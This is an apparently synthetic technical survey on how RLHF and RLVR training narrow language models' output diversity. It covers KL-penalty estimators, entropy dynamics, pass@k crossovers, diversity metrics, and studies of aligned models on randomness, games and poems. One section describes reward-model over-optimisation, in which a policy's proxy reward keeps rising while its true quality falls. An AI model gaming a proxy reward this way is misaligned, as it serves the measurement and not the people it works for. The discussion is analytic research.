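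For long responses, programs usually add up a separate loss for each token, which ignores how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. With k3, the sum penalises a forward KL at each token, but only after openings that the policy produced, so it isn't the forward KL over whole responses. The estimate also depends on rare events. If green falls to a probability of 0.0001, the average pull back toward it stays strong, but it comes from one sample in 10,000 with a weight of 2,000. Most training batches would contain no such sample.

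Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

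GRPO popularised putting k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss. The relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should use k1 in the reward, the unbiased setting, by default. However, the two settings penalise different divergences, so the same β may not penalise equally strongly in both, which could explain some of the difference. They also use "collapse" to mean a loss of accuracy, and did not compare how varied the answers were.

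Some programs also clip the log-ratio to stop rare responses from destabilising training. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that clipping reduces sampling noise but changes the objective, and that drawing more samples doesn't remove the error caused by this change. Beyond the clipping threshold, moving further from the reference model doesn't increase the measured penalty.

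### Entropy during RLVR

The same logit calculation predicts how quickly a policy loses entropy. If g_i is the change in each logit, then for small steps

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π_i, g_i)

with the covariance taken over the policy's own answers. In the example with F, G and W, the formula predicts a fall of 0.024 nats after one step, and the entropy does fall from 0.898 to 0.874. Entropy drops when training favours answers that are already likely. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an exact dividing line for rewarding a single token. Rewarding it lowers entropy if its probability is above e^(−H) and raises entropy if its probability is below. The line in the example is at 0.41, so reinforcing F narrows the policy and reinforcing G alone would widen it.

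In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues (2025) connected the loss of entropy in RLVR to this covariance, relating the entropy change between two training steps to the covariance of a token's log-probability and its advantage. Later tests of this relation gave conflicting results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports generally small rank correlations between the covariance and the observed change, and suggests this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent while practical training uses a different optimiser. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 runs and finds a close match, with the covariance predicting the direction of the change in 42 pairs and its size with a median error of 13%. Differences over many steps may be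 easier to predict than noisy changes from one step to the next. The 11 runs also exclude those that failed.

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives that, under simplifying assumptions including an exponentially decaying learning rate, the average reward is approximately c − a·exp(H), where H is the model's entropy and a and c are constants. On this account, the model gains reward as it loses entropy, but each further nat lost brings a smaller gain, and the reward cannot exceed c − a, its value at zero entropy. Low entropy would then limit further learning as well as variety.

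### More correct answers, fewer solvable problems

If training narrows a model too far, it may stop finding solutions that it could once reach with enough attempts. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. As training progressed, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

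Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%.

The tilted distribution cannot produce such a crossover. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, a share m of correct answers under the reference becomes

m·e^(1/β) / (m·e^(1/β) + 1 − m)

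which is larger than m at any β, as long as m is between 0 and 1. The optimum therefore has a higher pass@k than the reference for every prompt and every k. If pass@k falls on a training problem, training has missed the optimum. The benchmark problems were not training problems, so a second explanation is that the model learned habits that worked on the training set and applied them where they fail.

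Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, since a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the harder AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These checks support the result on easier problems but involve very few hard ones.

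Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions already within the base model's range but does not add new ones. Later work disputes how general this conclusion is. Mittal and colleagues found a gain for Qwen3-4B within 16 attempts on AIME, which is evidence against it, though 16 attempts may be too few to show whether the base model would eventually overtake the trained one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum. Training could extend a model's range on some problems and still narrow it on others.

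### Training with and without the penalty

Many RLVR developers omit the KL penalty, partly because it limits learning. DAPO, a widely used refinement of GRPO, removes it, and DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of only 0.001. Shah and colleagues found that smaller coefficients gave higher accuracy with both of their stable settings. But when they trained on responses from outdated versions of the policy, as large-scale systems do to save time, runs without a penalty became unstable, and a suitable penalty prevented this.

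A strong penalty preserves variety. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a range of coefficients, larger ones kept more kinds of correct solution but lowered pass@8. The penalty worked best in tasks where the reference model was varied. It offers less protection at the coefficients common in RLVR. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang and colleagues report that accuracy fell suddenly late in training for five recipes in two model families, including GRPO with a KL penalty.

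In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a similar failure more closely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME 2024 was about to decline, then continued from that checkpoint with a KL penalty, using the checkpoint as the reference. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only postponed the decline. With β at 1, the score remained stable but stopped improving. When they penalised distance from the original base model, performance deteriorated rapidly.

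The researchers measured the divergence in both directions after 100 further steps. Raising β reduced the reverse KL sharply, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and remained far larger. They concluded that the policy had moved onto a narrow set of shortcuts, and they attributed this to the reverse KL, which penalizes the policy only slightly when it stops giving answers that the reference model would give.

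The measurements in *ARMOR* fit that account, but the direction of the divergence is unlikely to be the whole cause. The main runs used k3 in the loss, which gives the gradient of a forward KL at each token. Runs with k2, which gives the gradient of the reverse KL, showed the same pattern. Weak coefficients and the rarity of samples from neglected responses could explain the pattern under both penalties. *ARMOR* also infers the loss of methods from the divergences and the falling scores, but a few tokens with very low probabilities can make the forward KL large without much change in the methods a model uses.

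### When the reward is imperfect

RLHF can also over-optimise a learned reward model, a problem that RLVR largely avoids. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained policies against a less accurate proxy. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score could keep rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

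In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies at a given distance from the starting point had the same gold score whatever the KL penalty's coefficient, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, and they left it out of their other reinforcement learning experiments. They warned that the result could be sensitive to training settings. Even their runs without the penalty had some restraint, because PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy. They measured quality but not variety, and two policies at the same distance can differ in variety, so early stopping and the penalty may affect variety differently.

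The fitted law for reinforcement learning was

R(d) = d·(α − γ·log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

with constants α and γ that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1) and declines beyond it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, with win rates as judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a new law that accounts for the amount of preference data. It explained 97 to 99% of the variance in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Their law also holds for best-of-n and for direct tilting of the reference distribution, so over-optimisation does not depend on the training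 failures described above.

Narrowing can make reward errors worse. Tang, Chen and He show that the error in a policy's average reward is at most the reward model's typical error on its training data times a factor that grows as the policy departs from those data. If the data came from the reference model and the policy keeps only a share m of the reference's responses, in their original proportions, that factor is 1/√m. For a policy that keeps 1% of the reference distribution, the error in average reward could therefore be up to ten times the reward model's typical error.

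## What counts as lost diversity, and how it is measured

The reverse KL measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, but it does not show whether the policy stopped producing wrong answers, rewordings of answers it still gives, or good ideas. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the responses, and the conclusion depends on what one looks for.

### Kinds of narrowing

Token entropy, which papers on RLVR often track, is the average uncertainty about the next token. It can be a poor measure of variety among whole responses. Suppose one model picks the first token of a 200-token response from ten equally likely options, and each option leads with certainty to a different essay. The model can produce ten different essays, but its entropy is only log(10)/200 = 0.012 nats per token. A second model always produces the same 200-token essay, except that it picks between two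 equally likely synonyms in 20 places. Its entropy is 20·log(2)/200 = 0.069 nats per token, six times as high, although the roughly one million strings it can produce all have the same content.

Per-input diversity is variety among several responses to the same prompt, and across-input diversity is variety among responses to different prompts. If X is a random prompt and Y a response to it, a standard identity links the two:

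H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y)

The entropy of the responses pooled over all prompts, H(Y), equals H(Y | X) + I(X; Y). H(Y | X) is the average entropy for a single prompt, and I(X; Y), the mutual information, measures how much the response depends on the prompt. A model that gives one fixed, fitting answer to each question has no per-input diversity but plenty across inputs. If a model instead tells one of the same ten stories with equal probability, whatever the prompt, its entropy is 2.3 nats both on each prompt and across all prompts. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference one prompt at a time, so it contains no term that compares answers to different prompts.

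A model can also lose its rare answers with little change in average measures of diversity. Suppose it gives two common answers 49.5% of the time each and a third answer 1% of the time. If it drops the third, the chance that two responses differ falls only from 0.510 to 0.500. An evaluator needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a 1% answer at least once, so the loss is also hard to detect by sampling.

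A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match actual frequencies. This is different from having varied output. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France has no variety but is well calibrated. If a model gives one answer to each question with near certainty but is right only 60% of the time, it is overconfident. A model can also vary its output and still be poorly calibrated, as when it simulates a fair coin and produces heads 80% of the time. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) cites earlier work that found aligned models more poorly calibrated than base models.

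*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that the term "mode collapse" was already familiar from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model. It is easily confused with "model collapse", the decay of models that train on text from earlier models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites Shumailov and colleagues' finding that the tails of the distribution progressively disappear under such training. If an answer has a probability of 1% and the next model learns from 100 samples, the answer is missing from them 37% of the time, and a model that never sees it is unlikely to produce it. Model collapse requires no reward or annotators, while RLHF can narrow a model within a single training run, starting from data that people wrote.

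### Measures and what they miss

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. Dividing the number of different n-grams, U, by the total number, T, gives a score that falls as texts get longer, because any long text reuses words. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this by dividing U by the number of different items that T random draws from a vocabulary of size V would produce:

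EAD = U / [V·(1 − (1 − 1/V)^T)]

A thousand random draws from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens produce about 990 different tokens, and 100,000 draws produce about 43,200. The uncorrected ratio of different tokens to total tokens therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.43, although both texts are equally random. EAD instead divides by the number of different tokens expected from random draws, so it is 1 for both.

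EAD treats a rewording as new content. It also pools all the responses to a prompt, so a phrase repeated within one response lowers the score as much as a phrase that two responses share. The correction is crude for longer n-grams because the formula uses the vocabulary size, although far more combinations of tokens are possible. The score can then exceed 1, so Karouzos and colleagues cap it at 1. On story prompts, they found that EAD rose from 0.23 for a base model to 0.80 for its fully trained version, while a measure based on meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the rise in EAD may be due to the base model repeating itself within a story.

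The measure based on meaning was embedding distance. A separate network turns each response into a vector, called its embedding. The cosine between two embeddings is near 1 for texts with similar meanings and near 0 for unrelated texts. Embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of responses. Most rewording has little effect on it, but two texts on the same subject can have similar embeddings even if one recommends a treatment and the other warns against it.

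Contradiction scores address that weakness. A classifier trained on natural language inference estimates the probability that one text entails another and the probability that the two contradict. For each pair of responses, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the second probability from the first and average the result over both orders. Diversity is 1 minus the average over all pairs, so it is 0 if all responses entail one another, 1 if they are neutral and above 1 if contradictions outweigh entailments. Since these classifiers are trained on single sentences, the method compares the first sentences of the two responses, then the second sentences, and so on. Two responses that make the same points in a different order can therefore be scored as unrelated. A high score can also come from a model that is merely inconsistent rather than one that represents several viewpoints.

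The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different responses. For K responses, let G be the K × K table of cosines between their embeddings, and let λ_1 … λ_K be the eigenvalues of G/K. They add up to 1, so they have an entropy, and

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i·log λ_i)

If 16 responses form two equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between them, G consists of two 8 × 8 blocks of ones, with zeros everywhere else. Each block has one eigenvalue of 8 and seven of 0. G/16 therefore has two eigenvalues of ½ and fourteen of 0. Their entropy is log 2, since the zeros contribute nothing, and the Vendi score is 2.

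The table compares the measures on five idealised sets of 16 responses. In the fourth row, the cosine between the two groups is 0.9.

| | Distinct answers | Embedding distance | Contradiction score | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 the same, 1 unrelated | 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| Two unrelated groups of 8 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Two contradictory groups of 8, in similar words | 2 | 0.05 | 1.07 | 1.22 |
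| All unrelated | 16 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

If two answers use similar words but one says yes and the other says no, the disagreement barely affects the embedding distance or the Vendi score, although users may care about that difference most. The Vendi score here uses the same embeddings as the distance, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge. The score also can't exceed the number of samples, so with 16 samples, a model with a thousand equally likely answers scores at most 16.

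The first column shows the number of functionally distinct answers, the measure used in the benchmark NoveltyBench. Responses belong to the same group if they would serve a user in the same way, even if their wording differs. This can be hard to decide. A judge model can do it for open-ended text, but each comparison takes compute and the model makes errors. For some problems, such as the tasks of d'Aliberti and colleagues, a program can do it exactly.

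Counts also depend on the number of samples. A model with four equally likely meanings produces 3.6 of them on average in 8 samples and almost exactly 4 in 32, so the number of meanings per sample falls from 0.45 to 0.125 with no change in the model. Accuracy matters too. If P is the probability of a correct answer and q_c is the share of solution c among correct answers, the expected number of distinct correct solutions in K samples is

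Σ_c [1 − (1 − P·q_c)^K]

The number of distinct correct solutions found in a fixed number of samples depends on accuracy as well as diversity. Suppose one model is right 20% of the time and divides its correct answers equally among four solutions, while another is always right but gives one solution 80% of the time and two others 10% each. In eight samples, the first finds 1.3 distinct correct solutions on average and the second finds 2.1. D'Aliberti and colleagues therefore prefer the chance that two correct responses give different solutions, 1 − Σ q_c², where q_c is the share of correct responses that give solution c. This is 0.75 for the first model and 0.34 for the second. On the three easier levels of their benchmark, frontier models answered 99% of questions correctly and averaged 0.23 on this measure, while one model with under 2 billion parameters, which could answer only about a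 quarter of its prompts, scored 0.57.

Human judgements give some indication of which measures to trust. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) compared three kinds of measure with human annotations. Judge models given a definition of diversity suited to each task had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the annotators, compared with 0.81 for embedding measures and 0.67 for vocabulary measures. The judge models' advantage partly reflects the question the annotators answered, but the order matches the weaknesses described above.

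### When losing answers is an improvement

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem 16 times, getting it right eight times and making eight unrelated mistakes. If each mistake counts as a separate answer, the Vendi score is 5.7. After training, the model gives the right answer all 16 times and the score is 1. Its output has become less varied by every measure in the table, but this is an improvement because only the wrong answers were lost.

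Suppose instead that the eight correct responses had used two unrelated methods, four times each, and that training left only one of them. The score again falls from 8 to 1. The model has lost a useful method as well as its mistakes, but the overall score can't show how much of the fall comes from each. Scoring only the correct responses separates the two losses, because that score stays at 1 in the first case and falls from 2 to 1 in the second. Karouzos and colleagues make this split on six tasks with checkable answers and find that the proportions vary greatly from task to task.

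Quality-filtered diversity counts variety only among responses that meet some standard. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called effective semantic diversity, which is the number of valid responses to a prompt that differ in meaning, divided by the total number of responses, K. Invalid responses add nothing to the count but are still included in K.

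To apply this without a judge model, they turned 108 competition problems into open-ended programming tasks. Each prompt describes the input format, gives an example and lets the model decide what the function should compute. A program is valid if it runs without an error and returns something on every test input. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on all the tests. The team sampled 32 programs per prompt from Llama-family base models and from versions trained with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning.

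The base models were the most varied by embedding distance, although few of their programs worked. Effective semantic diversity reversed the order, with every kind of post-training scoring above the base models. Reinforcement learning scored 2.5 standard deviations higher than SFT, while DPO's advantage over SFT was small and not statistically significant. The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning uses only one model family, Tulu 3, because the study has no other matched pair.

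The preference-tuned models scored higher than the SFT models because many more of their programs were valid. When Shypula and colleagues compared only the valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more. Suppose an SFT model produces 8 valid programs in 32 attempts, 7 of them different, and a preference-tuned model produces 24, 14 of them different. The preference-tuned model scores 0.44 (14/32) and the SFT model 0.22 (7/32), even though a smaller share of the preference-tuned model's valid programs are different. This result is often summarised as greater diversity among high-quality outputs, which is true only in the sense that the preference-tuned models produce more different valid programs per attempt.

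Which figure matters depends on how many attempts the user can make. Someone limited to 32 attempts is better off with the second model, but someone who can easily discard failures might keep sampling the first model until it has written 24 valid programs, and could end up with 20 different ones. Base models overtake RLVR-trained models in the pass@k comparisons for much the same reason. Shypula and colleagues did not test larger numbers of attempts, and they leave open whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

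The standard of quality also matters. The test excludes broken programs but not pointless ones, such as a function that returns its input unchanged. In a second experiment, a judge model rated the quality and similarity of stories written for 100 prompts, and Shypula and colleagues again report a large advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT. The scores in their appendix don't clearly support this, so the programming result is firmer. Averaged over three prompt formats, the SFT versions of Tulu 3 score 19.4 at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, while the PPO versions score 18.8 and 18.1.

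### Many views in one answer

Every measure so far compares one response with another. Lake and colleagues argue that this overlooks variety within a response. They use Sorensen and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of pluralism. A model has distributional pluralism if different samples express different views, and Overton pluralism if a single response presents the range of reasonable views.

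If a model answers a controversial question five times, three times with "yes" and twice with "no", the entropy of its stances is 0.67 nats. If training makes the model explain both sides every time, the entropy of its stances falls to zero, but someone who reads one response learns more than before.

Lake and colleagues found this pattern in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took 434 short questions on disputed topics, drew five responses to each from the base model and the chat model, and had GPT-4 classify each response as "yes", "no", "both" or neither. The base model mostly took one side, while the chat model answered "both" much more often and varied less in its stance between samples. The chat model's responses were also about eleven times as long. The overlap in vocabulary between two responses to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, which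 would count as lost diversity under a conventional measure.

They then looked for content missing from the chat model's responses. GPT-4 judged how helpful each base-model response to 50 open-ended questions from online forums and similar sources was, and how much of its information a chat response also covered. When the chat model left something out, the base response was usually unhelpful. They conclude that the apparent loss of diversity comes largely from quality control and from combining scattered information into one answer.

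In a further experiment, the base model received example answers from the chat model and a short summary of the answer it should produce. The best of its five responses resembled a chat response almost as closely as two chat responses resembled each other, with an overlap of 0.33 against 0.34 on the forum questions. So the base model could already write such answers, as one would expect if alignment mainly reweights a distribution, although the summary was a large hint.

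The evidence on lost viewpoints is more limited than the conclusion suggests. A clumsily worded unusual opinion could score low on helpfulness, and the analysis would then count its disappearance as quality control rather than lost diversity. The researchers also sampled at temperature 0.5, which already removed some of the base model's less likely answers. They tested only English questions and models of at most 7 billion parameters, and they warn against assuming that aligned models will handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings.

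Some requests call for a single answer, such as a title or a short story with one plot. Repeated samples for the same prompt are equivalent to the answers different people get when they ask the same thing. If per-input diversity is close to zero, a thousand people who ask for a story about a lighthouse get nearly the same story, and none of them can tell from their own copy. A list of ten titles helps each reader, but if everyone gets the same list, many will choose the first item.

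Balanced answers to controversial questions are also homogeneous. Every reader gets the same arguments, in the same order and with the same emphasis, and the answer may not show how many people hold each view. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* argues that where people's values differ, a homogeneous model is inevitably biased toward one part of the distribution. An answer that fairly covers the main positions is a partial exception, though someone still has to decide which positions to include.

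Automatic measures can't show whether a model has lost viewpoints, because they measure how much its responses vary without identifying the views in them. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model could drop a viewpoint while its responses remain varied, or appear collapsed even though it has preserved the stances that matter. Checking for lost viewpoints requires questions designed around particular groups and opinions.

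### Tasks where sameness is wanted

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* argues that how to measure and remedy sameness should depend on the task. It sorts prompts into categories, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference. For a factual question, any difference in the answer is a fault. For a mathematics problem, the method may vary but the final answer should stay the same. For a story, a new plot matters more than new wording.

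According to *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, methods that increase diversity without considering the task can fail in two ways. They may add variety that does not serve the request, such as synonyms in a story whose plot never changes, or they may add variety where users want consistency. Raising the sampling temperature for every prompt risks both. The paper instead adapts the sampling to the category of the prompt. In its experiments, this increased functional diversity on tasks where sameness is undesirable and left the answers consistent on the others.

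## How much less varied aligned models are

### The 2022 reports

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an online post from Conjecture by a writer known as janus, was an early account of mode collapse in language models. It described how text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered to developers, assigned far higher probability to its outputs than the base model davinci did. The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF".

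That explanation was wrong. Janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on written demonstrations and on samples that labellers had given the top rating. Janus stood by the observations and withdrew only the claim that RLHF had caused them. This kind of fine-tuning has no reinforcement learning step and no KL penalty, so neither can explain the narrowing of text-davinci-002.

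A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found the effect stronger in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which had higher entropy than base models in certain cases. But a reader commented that samples from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, seemed less varied than those from text-davinci-002. They may have reached different conclusions because the post measured the entropy of the output distribution, while the reader judged finished texts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect token-level and output-level diversity differently. Nobody outside OpenAI could settle the matter with these models, because their training differed in too many ways.

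### SFT against RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on about 120,000 posts with summaries, then by PPO against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. The KL penalty had a β of 0.05 and used the SFT model as its reference. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, using the same reward model.

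The comparison used 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, sampled at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's, as measured by EAD and embedding distance. Contradiction scores did not differ meaningfully, perhaps because reasonable summaries of one post rarely contradict each other.

To measure across-input diversity, Kirk and colleagues compared single summaries of different posts. RLHF again scored below SFT, but the gap was much smaller. Best-of-16 scored as high as SFT or higher by EAD and embedding distance, so the reward model alone does not explain RLHF's loss. They call this result the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's answers to different prompts more alike. Summarisation is a mild test of that, because a summary has to follow its post. Open-ended prompts would give a model more room to repeat the same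 story or argument.

The RLHF model also wrote better summaries than the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which neither model had seen in fine-tuning. Best-of-16 did better still on both.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and ordinary RLHF on newer models, using ten responses to each of 2,000 prompts, sampled at temperature 1. Each table cell gives the SFT score and then the RLHF score, and higher scores mean more variety.

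| | Distinct n-grams | EAD | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Gemma-2B | 0.404, 0.213 | 0.844, 0.735 | 0.462, 0.298 |
| Summaries, Gemma-7B | 0.358, 0.118 | 0.826, 0.660 | 0.456, 0.240 |
| Summaries, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.367, 0.172 | 0.830, 0.687 | 0.450, 0.303 |
| Summaries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.354, 0.228 | 0.823, 0.744 | 0.435, 0.334 |
| Instructions, Gemma-2B | 0.186, 0.169 | 0.735, 0.650 | 0.323, 0.233 |

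RLHF reduced the embedding distance between summaries of the same post by 23 to 47%. The n-gram diversity score fell by up to two thirds, but EAD, which corrects that score for length, fell by only 10 to 20%, so some of the larger drop may come from longer summaries.

Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models on general instructions. They suspected that their measures were at fault, because these suit short texts and RLHF models write longer answers. Sun and colleagues did find a loss on such prompts for Gemma-2B, where embedding distance fell by 28%.

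Both comparisons start from the SFT model, so they leave out any variety that SFT had already removed from the base model.

### A larger penalty and less variety

Kirk and colleagues also trained summarisation models with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Per-input diversity fell as β rose, and the quality of the summaries generally fell too. If the penalty preserved variety, a larger β should have kept the models closer to the SFT model and made them more varied.

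The tilted distribution is unlikely to be responsible for this. The optimum scores at least as well as the reference model, whose penalty is zero, so its gain in reward must cover its own penalty:

β·KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r]

If the average reward rises by 2, the optimum at β = 1 has a KL divergence of at most 2 nats from the SFT model. At β = 0.01, the same gain would allow up to 200 nats. The optimum at β = 1 is therefore close to the more varied SFT model. The network can represent distributions near the SFT model because it starts training as a copy of it.

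The low diversity at high β therefore looks like a failure of training. Kirk and colleagues do not explain it. One possibility is that their PPO code normalised the advantages, which rescales the learning signal to a standard size. A policy with little reward left to gain may then still take large steps, driven mostly by noise.

The result shows that raising β does not reliably restore diversity in practice, but it comes from one task and one implementation. D'Aliberti and colleagues found the opposite on problems with many checkable solutions.

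### Random numbers and games

Comparing a base model with its aligned versions is harder, because a base model may not follow the request. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, chose tasks simple enough for both kinds of model. They compared the 8 and 70 billion parameter base models of Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions of each. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct, which combines SFT, DPO and fine-tuning on the best of several samples. The other three came from the Tulu 3 recipe: one with SFT only, one that adds DPO, and the full version, which also adds reinforcement learning.

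The first task was to produce a random whole number from 0 to 10. Over 1,500 answers per model, the base models were not quite uniform, but the aligned models were at least roughly ten times further from uniform by a chi-squared measure. The aligned models strongly favoured 7, which people also pick too often when they try to be random, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The SFT version was the most uniform of the aligned models. Larger models were less uniform than smaller ones of the same kind, including among the base models. Adjusting the sampling temperature to account for differences in entropy did not remove the problem.

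Seven was also the base models' most common answer, but by a much smaller margin. A reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot reward randomness, since 7 is as good an answer as 3. If the rewards were equal, the tilted distribution would keep the reference model's proportions. The extra sevens must therefore come from SFT, from a reward that slightly favours 7, or from the feedback loop in training that increases small leads.

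West and Potts then asked for sequences of ten random numbers. Each model's overall counts of the numbers became more even, and at 70 billion parameters three of the four aligned models were closer to uniform than the base model. But the aligned models did this by avoiding repeats, which makes their sequences more predictable than random ones. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers contain 3.2 repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 contains none. Every aligned model most often produced sequences with no repeats, while the base models' sequences most often had three, as random ones do.

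Predictability is a disadvantage in some games. In rock paper scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. In a version of hide and seek, the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The program's win rate is therefore the average probability of the model's most likely choice. The table gives the percentage of rounds that each model lost.

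| | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 33.3 | 33.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Base | 47.9 | 49.4 | 33.1 | 24.5 |
| Tulu, SFT | 51.4 | 47.7 | 59.1 | 46.9 |
| Tulu, DPO | 58.1 | 55.2 | 75.0 | 65.1 |
| Tulu, full | 61.4 | 55.9 | 77.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama-Instruct | 57.8 | 67.1 | 56.5 | 69.0 |

In hide and seek, the 70-billion-parameter base model chose its most common place about a quarter of the time, while Llama-Instruct did so more than two thirds of the time. The gaps in rock paper scissors were smaller. The larger SFT model lost slightly fewer rounds than the base model, but the base model had the better overall score because it won more rounds and tied fewer. Aligned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

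West and Potts found that models with higher scores on a popular leaderboard tended to do worse on these tasks. They suggest there may be a basic trade-off between the two sets of skills, but all ten models belong to one family, and the pattern mostly reflects the difference between base and aligned versions. The games are better evidence of a practical loss than the random number tasks, because a model can call a program to get a random number, while an agent that bargains for a user may need to be unpredictable.

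### Poems

To test creative writing, West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter models write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. Each contest included five poems from the base model, five from Llama-Instruct and five from the full Tulu model. Online annotators compared the poems in pairs and chose the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred, with a separate group of comparisons for each question.

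The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests. If the three models were equally likely to win each contest, this would happen about 1% of the time. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it won the preference vote once. Its median rank for preference was 10.5 out of 15.

Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on such votes would reward pleasantness but not originality. The study is small, with about eight comparisons per poem for each question. It also measures how unusual the best poem seems rather than how much a model's poems differ from one another, although a model that always writes in the same style will have trouble producing an original poem.

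### Default views and steering

Variety also matters when people disagree about values. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) report in *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea* that alignment reduces models' conceptual diversity. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) cite this work in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* as evidence that post-training concentrates a model on one perspective. They then ask whether users can still get the other perspectives on request. For example, a model that recommends meat dishes by default does little harm if it switches when a user mentions being vegan.

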